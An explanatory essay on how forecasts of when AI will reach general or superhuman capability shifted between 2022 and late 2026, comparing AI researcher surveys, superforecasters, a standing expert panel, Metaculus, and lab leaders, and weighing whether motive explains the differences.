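The median forecast for when AI could do every task barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months, a rate of about −11 years per year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift in expert forecasts from mid-century towards the near term. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys.

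Some of the 13 years may have other causes. According to AI Impacts, the research group that ran both surveys, the 2022 survey drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six venues, so the mix of respondents differed. The medians also depend on the analysis. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

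The researchers' answers about smaller milestones give little reason to trust their forecasts. In 2022 their median date for AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, though the judges agreed that AI had reached that milestone in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. In 2023 the median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours.

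In a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Landymore reported that AI had proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of November 2026, about 28 years before that date. These forecasts were all too late, so the researchers' 2047 date is probably too late as well, although they could be wrong about poker and mathematics and still be right about full automation.

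### The superforecasters and the 2026 panel

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of forecasting short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning. They scored long-range answers partly by how well people predicted one another's forecasts, because they could not wait until 2060 for the results.

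The tournament defined "advanced AI" as a system that could pass the strong Metaculus question's tests of conversation, knowledge and coding, but play Montezuma's Revenge instead of assembling a model car. This definition was harder to meet than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's.

| Group, 31 October 2022 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (about 33) | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
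| All experts (about 24) | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts (9) | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

On the same day, the Metaculus crowd gave 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. The superforecasters' date for an easier milestone was therefore 20 years later than the crowd's date for a harder one. Discussion brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together, but the AI experts' forecasts ended up further apart.

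The superforecasters' answers also depended on the wording of the question. After the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI now defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as much. About 26% of them put the chance at 50% or more, but 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years. Hadshar concludes that their views appear inconsistent.

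The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In that round, AGI meant a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed.

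The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These medians leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median would be around 2057. That date could be a little later than AGI's arrival, because the members would need time to agree.

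The panel's expectations were rising slowly. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-point scale. AI progress was already outpacing the panel's short-range forecasts. The median expert thought AI's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

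### Changes of mind in November 2026

None of these surveys could reflect METR's study of Anthropic. Soon after that study, Sentinel, a group of forecasters outside the labs who watch for large-scale catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

The other came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been one of the best-known people arguing for later dates. In 2025 he argued that AI can't learn on the job as people do, and he gave 2028 as his median date for AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of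 years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

Mowshowitz did not move as far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher had appeared by the end of 2028.

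### Whether the camps moved on the same evidence

At the start of 2025, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave early dates for AGI. Wiblin links those dates, and the excitement outside the companies, to OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which could suddenly do things that earlier models had failed at badly.

He gives several reasons why forecasters then moved their dates later:

- **Narrow gains.** Training on mathematics and code made models better at mathematics and code, but not at booking a flight or organising an event.
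- **Thinking time.** More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer. The world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase.
- **Inefficient training.** A model might reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. One estimate put this kind of training at a millionth of the efficiency of learning from text.
- **Learning on the job.** Models didn't get better with experience as a new employee does.

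The Metaculus crowd's date for strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later, but mainly because they had corrected their model, so it was partly a coincidence that they moved in the same direction as the crowd. Hassabis predicted a longer wait for a time. Amodei and Legg hardly changed their dates. They may have had better information from inside their companies, or less reason to publicise bad news, and the dates alone can't show which.

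By July, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, had partly withdrawn one piece of the evidence behind the swing, the point about thinking time. Redwood Research had found that a successful AI run still cost about 3% as much as paying a person, even as the tasks got longer. Capable coding agents had also arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, without visible progress on learning from experience. He brought his own dates forward by about a year and thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely.

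People who agree about the evidence can also disagree about the date. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
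| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

After a year of results, people who expected AGI by 2030 had scored about the same as people who expected it later, which gave neither group much reason to defer to the other. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for AGI, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Lifland and Erdil disagree about how good a guide they are.

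The 2026 panel shows how large the effect can be. Its experts expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder is a horizon of one working year, which is eight doublings longer. At his doubling time of four months, that would arrive in 2032 or early 2033. The experts put AGI around 2050, about 17 years later. An Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the panel's AGI, but most forecasters who rely on time horizons don't expect a gap that long.

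### Whether money or alarm drives the dates

Critics often explain both camps' dates by motive. An early date helps a lab leader raise money and makes a risk forecaster's warning more urgent. Researchers' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs.

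Motive does not seem to fully explain the change in the camps' dates, because groups with less at stake shifted too. The researchers' date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the Metaculus crowd's date for strong AGI fell from 2057 to 2031 over roughly the same period. About 17 years of that 26-year drop had happened by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Neither group is entirely neutral, since AI researchers gain when their field looks important and Metaculus attracts AI enthusiasts. The superforecasters have the least at stake, and they too raised their estimates of AI's impact in 2026.

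Outside panels still give medians around 2050, about two decades later than the dates most lab leaders and risk forecasters give. Exaggeration would produce such a gap, as would better information inside the labs or a tendency for people who expect AGI soon to work on it.

Short-range forecasts partly test whether a group exaggerates, because people who exaggerate should keep missing in the same direction. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. jessicata found that most predictions in a list about 2025 had overestimated AI. The two results are compatible because the list collects striking predictions that people volunteered,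 while panel members answer whatever the organisers ask.

Todd's result counts against the idea that lab leaders simply invent early dates, though a good record on next year's benchmarks doesn't show that their AGI dates are right. Motive also poorly explains the history of some dates. In 2009, before DeepMind existed, Legg was already writing about 2028. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, which made their warning sound less urgent and brought them mocking headlines.

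Motive can more easily affect how companies describe their dates. Anthropic presented Amodei's earliest possible date as an expected one in a web post, and OpenAI judged that its research intern had arrived on time using a definition it wrote itself.
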